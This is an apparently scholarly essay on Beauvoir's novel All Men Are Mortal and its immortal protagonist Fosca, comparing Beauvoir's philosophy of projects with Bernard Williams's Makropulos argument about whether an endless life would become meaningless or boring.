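# Beauvoir's Fosca and the Meaning of Immortal Life

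## The story of Fosca, the man who cannot die

*All Men Are Mortal* (*Tous les hommes sont mortels*) is a novel by the French philosopher Simone de Beauvoir (1908–1986). Gallimard published it in Paris in 1946, and Leonard M. Friedman's English translation followed in 1955. Its central male character, Raymond Fosca, is an Italian nobleman born in the thirteenth century who drinks an elixir, stops ageing and finds that nothing can kill him. When the novel opens, in 1930s France, he has lived for more than six hundred years and no longer cares about anything he might do.

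Philosophers who ask whether an endless life would become tedious usually start from Bernard Williams's 1973 essay about another fictional character, Elina Makropulos. Beauvoir had already explored a similar case in a full-length novel, where readers can follow Fosca's loss of interest from one undertaking to the next.

The book is a story within a story. Klaw (1996), in *Subverting the Dominant Order*, counts 112 pages of prologue and 4 of epilogue, both told from the point of view of Régine, a French actress. Between them are 400 pages in which Fosca tells Régine his life story in the first person. He takes a little more than a day, with a few short breaks that show her reactions.

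### Régine and the man in the garden

Régine is twenty-eight, successful, and jealous of anyone else's happiness, even her friends'. She cannot bear the thought of dying and being forgotten. On tour in a provincial town, she notices a man who lies in the hotel garden all day, whatever the weather, and barely seems to eat or sleep. She envies him because she supposes he has never been bored. The man is Fosca, recently released from an asylum, and she announces that she will cure him.

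This is a way for her to pass the time, and she loses interest once she is back in Paris. Fosca follows her there. He tells her that she has fifty years left at most and that they will go quickly. Then he explains that he is immortal and, to prove it, cuts his throat with a razor. The wound closes in front of her and leaves a pink scar.

Régine believes she will live on in Fosca's memory forever, provided that he never confuses her with the other women he has known. She throws herself into the affair, neglects her friends and career, and tries to make him a playwright so that he can write parts for her. Roger, who is close to her, warns her that Fosca is mad, and that even a real immortal would forget her. Citing Beauvoir's memoirs, Da Motta reports in *Finitude e imortalidade em Todos os homens são mortais* that Régine loves Fosca because he is immortal, while he loves her in the hope of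 becoming like a mortal again. When he withdraws from her all the same, she goes after him and demands an explanation, and he answers by telling her the story of his life.

### Carmona

Fosca is born on 17 May 1279 in Carmona, an Italian city-state that Beauvoir invented. Braga and Pires (2018) give the fullest outline of his story in *Um Ensaio sobre o romance Todos os Homens são Mortais*. He grows up under a despotic duke, watches the city's leaders murder and replace one another, and takes power himself in 1311. He wants to make Carmona strong and prosperous, but he believes no ruler lives long enough to finish anything.

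Fosca's rule starts no better than those before it. A Genoese army besieges the city and the food runs out. Fosca sends the women, the children and the infirm into the ditches below the walls, where they will die and their rotting bodies will spread disease among the besiegers. An eighty-year-old beggar on his way to the ditches offers Fosca an Egyptian potion in exchange for his release, saying that it confers immortality. Fosca tries it on a mouse, which collapses and then revives. He drinks the rest, lies unconscious for four days and wakes up immortal.

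Reference works give different dates for when Fosca drinks the elixir. Da Motta has him drink it at twenty-one, so around 1300, and SF Encyclopedia's *de Beauvoir, Simone* also makes him immortal in the thirteenth century, while The Literary Encyclopedia's *Beauvoir. All Men Are Mortal* (2025) places the elixir in the sixteenth. The order of events in Braga and Pires points to the fourteenth century. Fosca already rules Carmona when the siege begins, and he governs it for some two hundred years more before giving it up, which rules out a date in the 1500s.

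Those two hundred years bring him very little of what he wanted. He wins and loses wars, and he answers revolts with massacres. Carmona grows rich, but then plague devastates it and kills his family. One of his sons, Tancrède, tries to assassinate him so that he can rule in his place, and Fosca kills him.

Later Fosca marries again to have another child, and this time he sets out to make one person perfectly happy. He gives this son, Antoine, every comfort and makes every decision for him. Antoine objects that there was no point in teaching him to think if he must follow his father's advice blindly. Antoine dies happy in his first battle, defending Carmona. Klaw blames Fosca for the death because he had never let Antoine gain the experience that might have saved him.

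Béatrice, who loved Antoine, refused Fosca while Antoine was alive. After the battle, Fosca forces her to marry him. She spends the rest of her life illuminating manuscripts in what she regards as a prison.

### From the Habsburg court to the barricades

Soon after Antoine's death, as fireworks over Carmona celebrate another victory, Fosca concludes that a single city is too small and that he would need to control the whole world to do any lasting good. He gives Carmona to the Habsburgs and enters their service, first as adviser to the emperor Maximilian I and eventually as mentor to Maximilian's grandson Charles V, ruler of Spain, its American colonies and the Holy Roman Empire. Fosca means to manage the earth as thriftily as he once managed Carmona's granaries, and he declares that reason, "my reason", will govern it.

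Fosca helps bring about war over territory, the persecution of Protestants, and the enslavement and killing of the Indigenous peoples of the Americas. After seeing the misery for himself on a journey to the colonies, he gives up on governing anyone and wanders off alone.

In the wilderness of North America, Fosca meets Pierre Carlier, an explorer close to death who is looking for a passage to China. Fosca saves his life and joins the search. For once the goal is someone else's, and Fosca tries to share Carlier's desire to reach it. In *Représentations de la masculinité dans « Tous les hommes sont mortels »*, Plăiașu quotes a passage in which Fosca watches Carlier eat and wishes to be that man, hungry and passionately in search of China. During a night of drums and drink with an Indigenous tribe, Fosca feels for a moment that he has become one of them.

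Fosca rescues Carlier from one danger after another, and Carlier comes to hate it, protesting that he needs to feel alive even if he dies trying. They never find the passage, and Carlier kills himself. Braga and Pires connect the suicide with his discovery that Fosca is immortal, while Klaw connects it with the years of unwanted protection. The two explanations are broadly compatible. Fosca stays on among Indigenous people for several generations.

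Fosca brings a fortune back from America and settles in eighteenth-century Paris, where he gambles and picks quarrels. By his own count he has fought eleven duels and killed his opponent every time, though he could not lose because he cannot die. He detests the young because they feel the whole future ahead of them, and the old because they feel a complete life behind them.

Chemistry holds his attention for longer, and he becomes known for it. Through it he also meets Marianne, who runs a salon and is working to found a public university for the sciences. He falls in love with her and asks whether she could spend a whole life beside him, but he does not tell her that he is immortal.

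When Marianne finds out, she is horrified. She tells him that she had given herself to him for life and death, while he had only lent himself to her for a few years, and that one day he will not even remember her name. Fosca clings to her for as long as she lives, but according to Klaw she dies bitter. After her death, he gives up his scientific work too.

Fosca makes one more attempt in Paris during the July Revolution of 1830 (Braga and Pires place these scenes in 1848), when he joins the insurgents, partly because one of them, Armand, is his great-great-grandson. Armand is the first person to learn the family legend and carry on as before. He wants to overturn the social order and has no interest in stories about the past. When Fosca looks at a portrait of Marianne, he wants to talk about her but doesn't, because to Armand she is one dead woman among millions.

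Laure, another of the revolutionaries, loves Fosca and accepts him as he is, including the past in which she did not exist and the future in which he will forget her. But he does not love her, and he finds that he wants nothing, for her or for himself. He walks out of the city, lies down in a forest and sleeps for sixty years. The people who find him do not believe his story and put him in an asylum, which he leaves shortly before Régine notices him in the garden.

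As he finishes, Fosca tells her about a recurring nightmare in which the whole world is white and dead, and only he and the mouse are left alive.

Régine changes as she listens. During one break in the story she reflects that death is a good thing, and during another she notices that she need not think about her own life as long as she is listening to Fosca. By the end, her childhood and her future mean nothing to her. Fosca tells her only that for her it will pass, and leaves. She takes a step and stops, still seeing herself as he has made her, no more than a gnat or a blade of grass. According to the Literariness plot summary, the novel closes with Régine "defeated" and letting out "the first scream".

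### Reception

Critics have been divided, and several of the unfavourable ones complain about the characters. Klaw collects their verdicts: Robert Cottrell called the characters wooden, Frances Keene felt in 1955 that Fosca never comes to life, and Terry Keefe thought that Beauvoir had failed to join Fosca's narrative to Régine's. Kirkus Reviews' *All Men Are Mortal*, by contrast, found the scenes with Fosca's son and with the girl he loved "vivid and moving". Klaw argues that the protagonist is Régine, not Fosca as most readers have assumed. The beginning and end are told from Régine's point of view, and the reader never learns what Fosca is thinking in the present, only what Régine makes of him. His account is also unreliable, because he says he has learned not to decide for other people, yet he pursues Régine against her wishes and makes her hear him out. For Klaw, setting a man's very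 long story inside a woman's short one reproduces the way men's version of history has lodged in women's minds, and Régine's scream is that of someone who has seen this and cannot yet act on it. The structural argument is persuasive, and it gives the frame a purpose that Keefe could not find. Klaw's further claim that the novel's final message has little to do with Fosca's immortality is harder to accept, because Beauvoir's own summary treats Fosca as the main character, and Régine is crushed by the comparison between her few decades and his endless ones.

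### Three kinds of long or endless life

"Immortal" can describe different conditions, and what we can infer from Fosca depends on which one he is in. A *necessarily immortal* life cannot end at all, even by violence or by choice. A *contingently immortal* life has no natural end, because the body never wears out, but it can still end through accident, murder or suicide. *Radical life extension* makes healthy human life far longer than its present maximum, but death remains possible throughout.

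Fosca is necessarily immortal, meaning that nothing can kill him. In the fourteenth century, conspirators burst into his palace and stab him. He can still be hurt; in a line quoted in TIME's *Books* column, which reviewed the English translation, he feels "a sharp pain between my ribs" but carries on killing them. Some three hundred years later, by TIME's reckoning, he shoots himself in the chest and then in the mouth, and survives. He also uses a razor on himself in Paris, but only as a demonstration for Régine. A few failed killings could not prove that nothing will ever work, but Fosca is certain that nothing will. Da Motta quotes a passage in which Fosca, after everyone he has loved has died, reflects that a mortal man in his place could have refused to go on and killed himself, whereas he is a slave to the life that drags him forward.

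If the elixir had made Fosca only contingently immortal, the conspirators' sword would have killed him in Carmona. It would also have killed a man whose doctors had given him several centuries of healthy life. Either man could have chosen to die, as Elina Makropulos can by declining another dose of her elixir.

Fosca is the only human being who cannot die. The classification leaves this out, though it may matter as much as his immortality itself. Everyone he governs, fathers, befriends or marries is mortal, and the only other immortal creature is a mouse. If all of Carmona had drunk from the same bottle, its citizens would also have been necessarily immortal, but Fosca would still have had Antoine and Béatrice for company six centuries later.

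## Why Fosca's projects stop mattering to him

Beauvoir wrote her first philosophical essay, *Pyrrhus and Cineas*, in 1943, the year she began *All Men Are Mortal*. It appeared in 1944 and takes its title from a conversation in Plutarch. King Pyrrhus tells his adviser Cineas that he will conquer Greece, then Africa, then Asia Minor and Arabia, and then go on to India. Each time Cineas asks, "And after that?" When Pyrrhus finally answers that he will rest, Cineas asks why he does not rest right away.

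### Beauvoir's answer to Cineas

On this point, Beauvoir sides with Pyrrhus. Berk (2021), in *Beauvoir's Philosophy of Meaning in Life*, reconstructs her reasons. People have no fixed nature and make themselves what they are by acting, so they are always reaching beyond the present toward some end they have chosen. Beauvoir calls any such undertaking a *project*, including pleasures and even thoughts. Complete rest is therefore impossible, and it would not satisfy anyone who achieved it, since people who imagine paradise soon ask what they would do there. A project gives meaning to a person's life only while they are engaged in it, which is why finishing a book can be a let-down. The remedy is to start another book or some other project.

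The philosopher Kieran Setiya, who has written about midlife crises, thinks a life spent pursuing one accomplishment after another can come to seem hollow. Berk replies on Beauvoir's behalf that this feeling may be common but is mistaken, because each project gives life meaning while it lasts.

Beauvoir also thinks that projects need other people. Cineas can always ask why anyone should have bothered with a particular project, and Kosch (2026), in *Simone De Beauvoir on Justification and Oppression*, reads Beauvoir as looking for some sense in which a finished project was necessary. She finds it in what other people go on to do, and does not believe that God, objective values or pure reason can supply it.

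A philosophical work stays alive as part of something larger only if later philosophers continue its inquiry, as Hegel perhaps continued Kant's. Propping a door open with the book doesn't count, since any heavy object would do, and neither does an extremist's use of it for ends its author would have hated. Still, Beauvoir says, Kant's project did not extend to infinity. Kosch explains that a product that lasted for ever would be no improvement, because no project could attract partners for ever and still be definite enough to be Kant's.

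For this reason Beauvoir thinks the end of humanity would do more damage to her projects than her own death. In a line Berk quotes, she says the sole survivor of a worldwide catastrophe would have to try to bring humanity back, or else have "nothing left to do but die". In Fosca's nightmare of a white, dead world, he would not even be able to die.

By this account, Fosca ought to do well, since he always has time for another project and there are always new people to take up the last one. For some five hundred years after drinking the elixir, he does what Beauvoir recommends, moving on from Carmona to the empire, exploration, chemistry and revolution, but then he stops. *Skandal śmierci* (Bartosiak, 2026) quotes a passage in which he calls immortality a terrible curse and complains that he will never die and yet has no future. Why can't he begin again?

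### Nothing at risk

Carlier, the explorer, would rather die trying than have Fosca keep him safe. The passage to China matters to Carlier partly because he may starve before he finds it and has only one lifetime to look. Fosca may also fail to find it, but he would lose only some years of an endless life. He cannot lose his duels, and at the barricades he faces the same gunfire as Armand without being in any danger. He therefore cannot be brave in battle or give his life for anyone.

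The absence of danger helps to explain why Fosca envies Carlier's hunger, but not why he stops caring, because he still has much to lose. Carmona can fall to its enemies, Antoine can die, and Marianne has only one life to share with him. Such losses still hurt him long after the elixir has made him safe. In an essay quoted in That Which's *De Beauvoir on Death*, Beauvoir also writes that death does not exist for her while she is alive, and that her project "goes right through it without meeting any obstacles". If the prospect of dying makes so little difference to a mortal's project, it is hard to see why Fosca's projects would need it to matter to him.

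### What Marianne, Laure and Armand say

Marianne's complaint that Fosca had only lent himself to her can be read as a complaint about the share of his life that their marriage takes up. A 40-year marriage takes up 57 per cent of a 70-year life, but just under 7 per cent of a 600-year life. In a life without end, its share is 40/*T*, where *T* is the number of years lived so far, and this falls toward zero as *T* grows. Fosca could spend about 57 per cent of his time married by marrying for 40 years out of every 70, but each wife's share would still shrink toward zero.

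The share of a life that a project fills probably isn't what matters. A woman who marries at thirty and is widowed at forty has spent a quarter of her life married if she dies that year, but only an eighth if she lives to eighty. Nobody would say that the extra forty years halved the marriage's importance.

Marianne also fears that Fosca will forget her. That would be a real loss, but it would come from the limits of his memory, and an immortal with a good enough memory might avoid it. Fosca still talks about Marianne to Régine in the 1930s, more than a century after Marianne's death. The inequality between them is a harder problem. Marianne gives him her only life, and he has nothing equally scarce to give her. But this is a problem only because one of them is mortal, since two immortals would each give the other the same tiny share of their lives.

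Laure accepts Fosca on unequal terms, knowing that he will forget her. If Marianne's grievance were the only obstacle, Laure's acceptance would have removed it. Fosca still feels nothing for Laure, so by this point the obstacle must lie in him.

Armand applies a similar acceptance to politics. He tells Fosca that a limited future and a limited life are enough for human beings, and that he would be satisfied to know that in fifty years the law would keep children out of factories. He does not need to live to see the reform, or for it to last for ever. This is close to what Beauvoir says about Kant, and it lets Armand answer Cineas's question, "And after that?", by leaving the decision to the people alive then.

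Fosca cannot give quite the same reply, because he will still be alive then. He may see Parliament weaken the factory law, or employers evade it. But many mortals also outlive their successes, and an old reformer who sees a government repeal her law need not conclude that it did nothing for the children it once protected. The reform is justified by what it does for those children, however long Fosca lives. He can follow Armand's reasoning, but it no longer moves him because he does not care enough about the children.

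### How Fosca treats other people

Fosca's conduct may be partly to blame. If a project survives only when others freely take it up, forcing them is no use. Beauvoir thinks one has to appeal to them instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone de Beauvoir*, the person making the appeal must be free to speak, and those who hear it must be equals, with enough health, leisure and security to respond. Kosch concludes that oppressors deprive themselves of the partners they need, and that the recognition they get from people who have no choice is only a show. According to Berk, Beauvoir's real objection to Pyrrhus is also that his conquests are pointless because they trample on other people's freedom, and Cineas gave the wrong reason when he objected only that they would have to end.

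Fosca makes the same mistake at home, with Antoine and then with Béatrice. When he criticises the life Béatrice leads as his wife, she asks him, "Did I choose?" Klaw connects these episodes with Beauvoir's account of love in *The Ethics of Ambiguity* (1947). Beauvoir holds that loving someone genuinely, rather than wanting to own them, means loving them as a separate person, including the freedom that lets them escape the lover's control.

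Fosca's domination of others does not seem to explain why his projects stop mattering to him, because they don't recover as he gives it up. With Carlier, he adopts someone else's goal, though he overprotects him. He deceives Marianne, which denies her a choice she was entitled to make, but he does not force her to stay. He ends up caring least when he is with Armand and Laure, the people he leaves most free and to whom he gives no orders at all.

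Fosca didn't need the elixir to become a tyrant, either. Carmona's mortal dukes had ruled in the same way before him, and he sent the women and children into the ditches before he drank it. Immortality gives him more opportunity for tyranny and a better excuse. Klaw notes that he cites his greater knowledge of the world as a reason for keeping women and younger men out of its affairs. Since all other men are younger than Fosca, he would struggle to find the equals that Beauvoir thinks a person needs. He would have less trouble if other people were immortal too.

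### The search for a final result

As a mortal ruler, Fosca blamed the shortness of life for everything that rulers leave unfinished. The elixir lets him test this belief, and he still finishes nothing, even with centuries of life and an empire's resources.

Beauvoir thinks nobody could lead everyone to a final goal. Our ends, she writes in a passage that Kosch translates, are "never anything except new points of departure". If Fosca's subjects reached the prosperity he had planned for them, they would use it to pursue new and different goals. Another passage, printed in English in Partisan Review (1946), describes a leader who keeps going back for the stragglers on his march. Some people stay where they are, others take a different road, and a few try to stop the march altogether. Beauvoir says that when persuasion fails, the leader can only use violence. The wars and persecutions of Fosca's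 years at the Habsburg court support her claim.

Religious believers have tried to answer Cineas by choosing an end that has nothing beyond it. In *Pyrrhus and Cyneas*, Beauvoir (1946) gives the example of the Crusaders and their motto, "God wills it". She objects that a perfect and complete God already has whatever he wills, so people have nothing to do for him. They would be like an explorer lost in the desert, who can go whichever way he likes but will never arrive anywhere. Fosca's plan for humanity has a similar flaw, because if he ever made the world perfect, neither he nor its people would have anything left to do for it.

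The problem is what Fosca wants, and mortals can want it too. A mortal emperor may die believing that his heirs will finish the work, or that he would have finished it himself with another twenty years, but Fosca has had the extra years and knows that they did not help.

Fosca could have avoided both faults, the domination and the demand for a final result, without becoming mortal, but they do not explain every project he abandons. His work in chemistry oppresses nobody and is not meant to bring about a final state of the world, yet he gives it up after Marianne dies. Bereavement seems a better explanation here. Fosca attaches his work to a person, and it loses its point when that person dies. This happens to mortals too, though seldom so many times, and it happens to Fosca because the people around him can die.

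### Death and finitude

These explanations reflect a more general dispute about whether human choices matter because people die. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that human existence is "being-toward-death". He held that nobody can die in another person's place, that death is certain although its date is not, and that people make their lives their own by facing it. Beauvoir rejects this view in *Pyrrhus and Cineas*. She says that human projects aim at particular ends, and that people do not hunt, fish or write books for the sake of dying. Mussett (2006), in *Ageing And Existentialism*, explains that for the early Beauvoir a person's finitude lies in their actions and does not depend on their eventual death.

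Jean-Paul Sartre had already separated finitude from death in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). By finitude he meant the limits people give themselves when they choose some possibilities over others. According to Bartosiak, he held that even an immortal would be finite, because anyone who makes himself through his choices becomes a limited being with only one life. Time runs in one direction for immortals too. Fosca could raise another son more wisely than he raised Antoine, but he could not raise Antoine again. If Sartre is right, Fosca's choices are as irreversible as Carlier's, and the elixir has not made them trivial.

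Beauvoir took up the point in the biology chapter of *The Second Sex* (1949). She grants Sartre that one can conceive of an existence that is finite yet has no end in time. But she says that without death, people's relation to the world and to themselves would change so profoundly that an immortal would no longer be what we call human. This is compatible with Sartre's claim that an immortal would still have to choose. It also does not imply that an immortal's life would be empty, since a life very unlike a human one could still matter to whoever was living it.

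Beauvoir went further in her memoir *The Prime of Life* (1960). Berk quotes her as saying there that she had wanted *Pyrrhus and Cineas* to show that without death "there could be neither projects nor values". This is hard to reconcile with the essay itself, in which projects extend beyond death. Berk's solution is that, for Beauvoir, people must be mortal for their lives to have meaning, even though their projects are not about death. Berk admits that Beauvoir's reason for this is "not entirely clear" and looks to Fosca for a clue. Because he is immortal, he has lost all his interests and desires. Without them he hardly pursues any projects, and since projects give a life meaning, his life has none.

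The last part of this argument follows from Beauvoir's theory. The beginning is weak because it describes what happened to Fosca without explaining why a person who cannot die should stop wanting things. Fosca went on wanting things for centuries. His apathy is also hard to reconcile with the theory's claim that human beings cannot help having projects, since he came about as close to having none as anyone could when he slept in the forest for sixty years. Either people can stop having projects, or Fosca is no longer human in the sense Beauvoir meant in *The Second Sex*.

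Beauvoir's late study *Old Age* (1970) suggests another possibility, that Fosca is worn down by the six centuries behind him and not by the endless time ahead. She writes that as people grow old, their future shortens, their past grows heavier, and many retreat into memory and habit. Mussett finds this hard to reconcile with Beauvoir's early ethics, in which the future stays open at any age. Fosca has the heavy past without the short future, and he withdraws in much the same way. If his past is the cause, an antidote to the elixir might come too late to help him.

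Beauvoir discussed the novel in *Force of Circumstance* (1963), the next volume of her memoirs. She said its themes were starting points for uncertain wanderings, not theses, so she did not intend Fosca's story as a proof that life needs death. The recurring theme was a conflict between the point of view of death, the absolute and the distant star Sirius, and that of life, the individual and the earth. Mortals can also look at themselves from Sirius, as Régine does when she sees herself as a gnat, but most of them return to the earthly point of view when they have something to do, and Fosca no longer can. Armand knows how little fifty years of factory reform would look from Sirius, but he carries on planning the uprising.

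## Williams's Makropulos case compared with Fosca's

The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) also thought that an endless human life would lose its meaning, but he attributed the loss to what happens to a person's desires over a very long time. He made this argument in *The Makropulos Case*, a 1972 lecture that he published the following year. He does not mention Beauvoir in it.

### Elina Makropulos

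Williams took his example from a 1922 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček later made into an opera. According to Hektoen International, Janáček left out the play's debate and tried to make its heroine more sympathetic, so the opera is more dramatic and less philosophical than the play.

Elina Makropulos is the daughter of a physician at the court of a sixteenth-century emperor. Her father tests an elixir of life on her, and it stops her ageing for three hundred years. Williams says she stopped ageing at forty-two and is 342 when the play takes place. *The (un)desirability of immortality* (Pereira and Timmerman, 2020) gives her biological age as thirty-seven, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. She has lived under a series of names with the initials E. M. and is now a celebrated singer. The elixir is wearing off, so she has come to Prague to recover the formula.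 But she has grown cold and indifferent, and says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She decides against another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula.

### Reasons to go on living

The followers of Epicurus argued that death cannot harm the dead, because they no longer exist. Williams replies that people want things, and that death prevents them from getting many of them. But some desires give nobody a reason to stay alive. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, gives the example of wanting to wear youthful clothes in one's nineties, if one lives that long. Williams calls such desires conditional. To show that not all desires are like this, he describes someone who rationally considers suicide and decides against it. The desire that leads her to go on living, perhaps to see her child grow up, is a *categorical desire*.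 It cannot be conditional on her being alive, because it determines whether she will be.

Most people have a network of such desires and can survive the loss of one. Williams doubts that a bare wish to stay alive could replace them all, because someone who seriously asks why she should go on living needs to want something besides staying alive.

The argument so far implies that death is a misfortune, and Williams thinks it normally is. But Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, points out that on this view people can also die too late, after their reasons for living have run out. Williams believes this would happen to anyone who lived long enough. He sets two conditions for wanting to live for ever: the person who lives for ever must be recognisably the one choosing now, and the life must offer something to the aims she has now. Whether anyone could keep meeting both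 conditions depends on what happens to her character.

### If character stays the same

Elina still has the character she had at forty-two. Williams argues that if the same sorts of things keep happening to her, her relationships will fall into patterns she cannot escape. If new sorts of things happen and her character still doesn't change, that can only be because they no longer affect her. He doesn't think a different woman would have done better: "it is enough, almost, that she has a human character at all".

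The American philosopher John Martin Fischer objects that some pleasures are repeatable. Someone may want to climb Mount Everest only once, but she can enjoy a favourite song indefinitely if she doesn't play it too often. This is a good answer to the charge that repetition must become unpleasant, but it's less clear that it answers Williams, because people mostly want such pleasures only if they are going to be alive anyway. The prospect of hearing the song again would rarely persuade someone considering suicide to go on living.

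Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin have also looked for projects that nobody could finish, such as reading every novel while novelists keep writing more. Shelly Kagan doubts that this would help. He says that after billions of works of art, a person could still find works they hadn't seen, but none new in a way that would engage them afresh. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that close relationships are different, because it would be absurd to say that after a certain number of them, one more would add nothing to a person's life.

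Attila Tanyi and Karl Karlander make a case for curiosity in *Immortal Curiosity* (2013). A curious person can keep the same character while the objects of her curiosity change, which seems to let her avoid both repetition and detachment. Williams had considered a life of endless intellectual inquiry and objected that someone perpetually absorbed in it would lose herself, leaving it unclear who was living for ever. But curiosity doesn't have to be so absorbing, since even mathematicians take breaks from their work.

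Williams seems to demand total absorption. He writes that an endless life would need "something that could be guaranteed to be at every moment utterly absorbing". Fischer asks why, since nobody expects this of a mortal life. Gorman answers that Williams has a particular kind of boredom in mind. People can be bored with one thing or with everything, and their boredom can pass or be permanent. Only permanent boredom with everything would leave someone without a reason to live, so this is the kind an immortal would need a guarantee against. Someone in this state has noticed that nothing left in the world can engage her, which is more than a bad mood. That is why Williams calls boredom a reaction "almost perceptual in character" to the poverty of one's relation to the world.

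Gorman also explains how someone might get there. Nobody can take an interest in just anything, even if the world offers infinitely many pursuits. Suppose that, given who she is and what she has already done, a person could come to care about only *n* pursuits, and that she exhausts them after *t*₁, *t*₂, … *t*ₙ years. Even if she takes them up one at a time, her interests will last at most *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ years, a finite total that an endless life must exceed. She cannot solve the problem by deciding that she needs a new interest. An interest adopted for that reason would be like a traveller's interest in finding her seat on a plane, which she has only because she wants to get to London.

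The total is finite only if every pursuit eventually runs out, and Gorman rejects this premise. Self-improvement might never run out. Christopher Belshaw suggests that forgetting could also renew a pursuit, since the twentieth *Hamlet* is dull only to someone who remembers the other nineteen. Roy Perrett, however, finds the thought of such a life nauseating. Gorman concludes that some people with special psychological features might be able to enjoy immortality, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

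Choosing immortality is a worse bet if the person cannot get out of it. Elina could extend her life three hundred years at a time and stop when she had had enough, whereas Fosca committed himself forever with a single drink, after trying it on a mouse.

### If character changes

An immortal might also escape boredom by coming to care about different things, as mortals do. Aaron Smuts accuses Williams of overlooking a life whose categorical desires evolve and overlap. But Williams argues that if a person's character changed enough, the future would no longer satisfy anything she wants now. Pereira and Timmerman support Williams with a case from Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old with at most five years to live can take a cure that will give her about sixty more, probably happy ones. The cure will also give her a completely different personality, with different friends, tastes and plans. Pereira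 and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse.

The cure works instantly, however, while most people change gradually. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the threads in a rope, which overlap and don't all end together. Marya Schechtman answers that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly.

Which traits change may also matter. Mitchell-Yellin cites studies by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, who asked people to imagine meeting someone they had last seen forty years earlier, at the age of twenty-five. Respondents were more likely to say the acquaintance had become a different person if she had lost her sense of right and wrong than if her memory or preferences had changed. An immortal who gave up opera for chemistry might therefore still count as the same person.

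David Benatar's objection is harder for Williams to answer. Children grow into adults whose concerns would baffle them, yet they surely have reason to grow up. Pereira and Timmerman write that one of them wanted to play professional soccer as a child and had no idea what being a philosopher involved. If Williams's condition gives that child no reason to reach adulthood, it is too strict. Williams later allowed that someone might regain an interest in a remote future if she could see the series of changes leading to it. This concession is sensible, but it weakens his case against an immortal who changes gradually.

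Williams's argument is stronger against a succession of lives that have no psychological connection to one another. He doubts that they would all belong to one person. Even if they did, someone deciding now whether to live them would have no aims that the later lives could satisfy. He thinks that remembering the earlier lives would not help. Teiresias, a seer in Greek myth, lived both as a man and as a woman. Someone who similarly passed through every sort of life and remembered them all would have no character of her own. Williams thinks she would be less a person than a phenomenon.

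### Boredom and meaning

Thaddeus Metz accepts that an endless life might be boring but denies that this would make it meaningless. He argues that if Mother Teresa had found her work among the poor boring from beginning to end, her life would still have been significant because she helped a great many people. *Benatar and Metz on Cosmic Meaning and Anti-natalism* reports that he also does not think a life must lose meaning as boredom takes up more of it.

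Metz and Williams partly address different questions. Williams asks whether a person has anything to live for from her own point of view, and Metz asks whether her life is worth something. A bored Fosca could still help Armand to keep children out of factories, and on Metz's view his life would be more meaningful if he did, though that wouldn't make him want to help.

In *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), Mikel Burley argues that neither Williams nor Chappell has firm grounds, and gives four reasons for suspecting that their debate is not yet conceptually coherent. The same caution applies to the fictional cases, because Čapek and Beauvoir could have written happier immortals. Elina and Fosca can illustrate an explanation of why endless life would fail, but they can't show that it would.

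### Fosca beside Elina

At first sight, Fosca resembles Elina. Williams treats Elina's boredom as both the cause of her loss of desire and the loss itself. Fosca, as Berk notes, calls himself "a dead man". Literariness' *Analysis of Simone de Beauvoir's All Men Are Mortal* (2022) attributes to him a "torturous over-satiation" and an endless desire for desire. That desire for desire fits Gorman's view that wanting to have an interest is not enough to give a person one.

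But Fosca reaches this state differently. His character changes, unlike Elina's, and he takes up new concerns when old ones fail, as Williams's critics recommend. As the young ruler of Carmona, he might have been appalled to learn that he would one day give the city away. Even so, he tells the whole story as his own, and his complaint to Régine is not that he has lost his identity, so neither side of Williams's dilemma describes him very well.

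The order of events is also a difficulty for Williams. If TIME's *Existentialist Methuselah* gives the correct dates, Fosca tries to shoot himself before he meets Marianne. Had he been mortal, he would have died believing, wrongly, that life had nothing left for him. In Gorman's terms, his boredom was still the kind that passes. Kagan's claim about diminishing returns doesn't fit Fosca either, since he falls in love with Marianne after several centuries and more than one marriage.

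Elina loses her desires even though what she desired is still available to her. She can still sing, and audiences still want to hear her. Mitchell-Yellin argues that if a person's categorical desires make her who she is, an Elina who had lost them all would no longer be Elina. He suggests that she still has them but no longer identifies with them, and that values explain this better than desires do. Someone who wants a watch should stop wanting it once she has it, but she can go on treasuring it and looking after it. He therefore thinks that an immortal should fear losing what she values more than getting what she wants.

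This describes much of Fosca's life. He gives up chemistry because Marianne has died, not because he has exhausted the subject. It doesn't explain why he cannot love Laure, who is alive and loves him. By then his desire has also failed, but after a long series of losses. Williams could reply that Fosca has taken longer than Elina to run out of interests, but nothing in the story favours that explanation over grief.

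Other people play a small part in Williams's explanation. He grants that Elina must conceal her condition from everyone close to her, and that she would be less isolated if they shared it. But he thinks everyone in a world of people like her would be just as bored, and he doubts that much would happen there. Fosca's case is different because so many of his troubles, including the loss of Marianne, come from being the only immortal person.

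Elina can also choose to die. Like a person considering suicide, she faces the question of whether to go on living, and a categorical desire would settle it. Fosca doesn't face that question, because he will stay alive whatever he wants. He lacks something to do with his time, and he can't escape that lack by dying. Williams's argument doesn't depend on death being impossible, since Elina becomes bored while she can still die. He attributes her boredom to human character, and the absence of death matters only because it gives character enough time to produce boredom. Beauvoir instead attributes the problem to the absence of death itself when she remarks that there could be no projects or values without death.

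Fosca's story therefore supports the idea that it would be unbearable to be the only person who cannot die and to outlive everyone he loves. It gives much less support to Williams's idea that any human being would eventually run out of interests.

Berk's *Simone de Beauvoir on the Curse of Immortality* (2024) also finds more in the novel than an argument about boredom. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the main argument is that an immortal life would necessarily lack meaning, love, identity and virtue, four values that make human life worth living. Berk identifies four further arguments, one for each value. Williams deals with meaning and identity, but his case does not rest on love or virtue. The novel only weakly supports the claim that an immortal life would "necessarily" lack these values, because Fosca does love Marianne for as long as she lives, and although he cannot risk his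 life for her, he could have been honest with her.

### The fear of death

Early in his lecture, Williams says that, in a sense, "death gives the meaning to life". He adds that some existentialists, whom he doesn't name, seem to have thought it does so because people fear death, and that he will not follow them.

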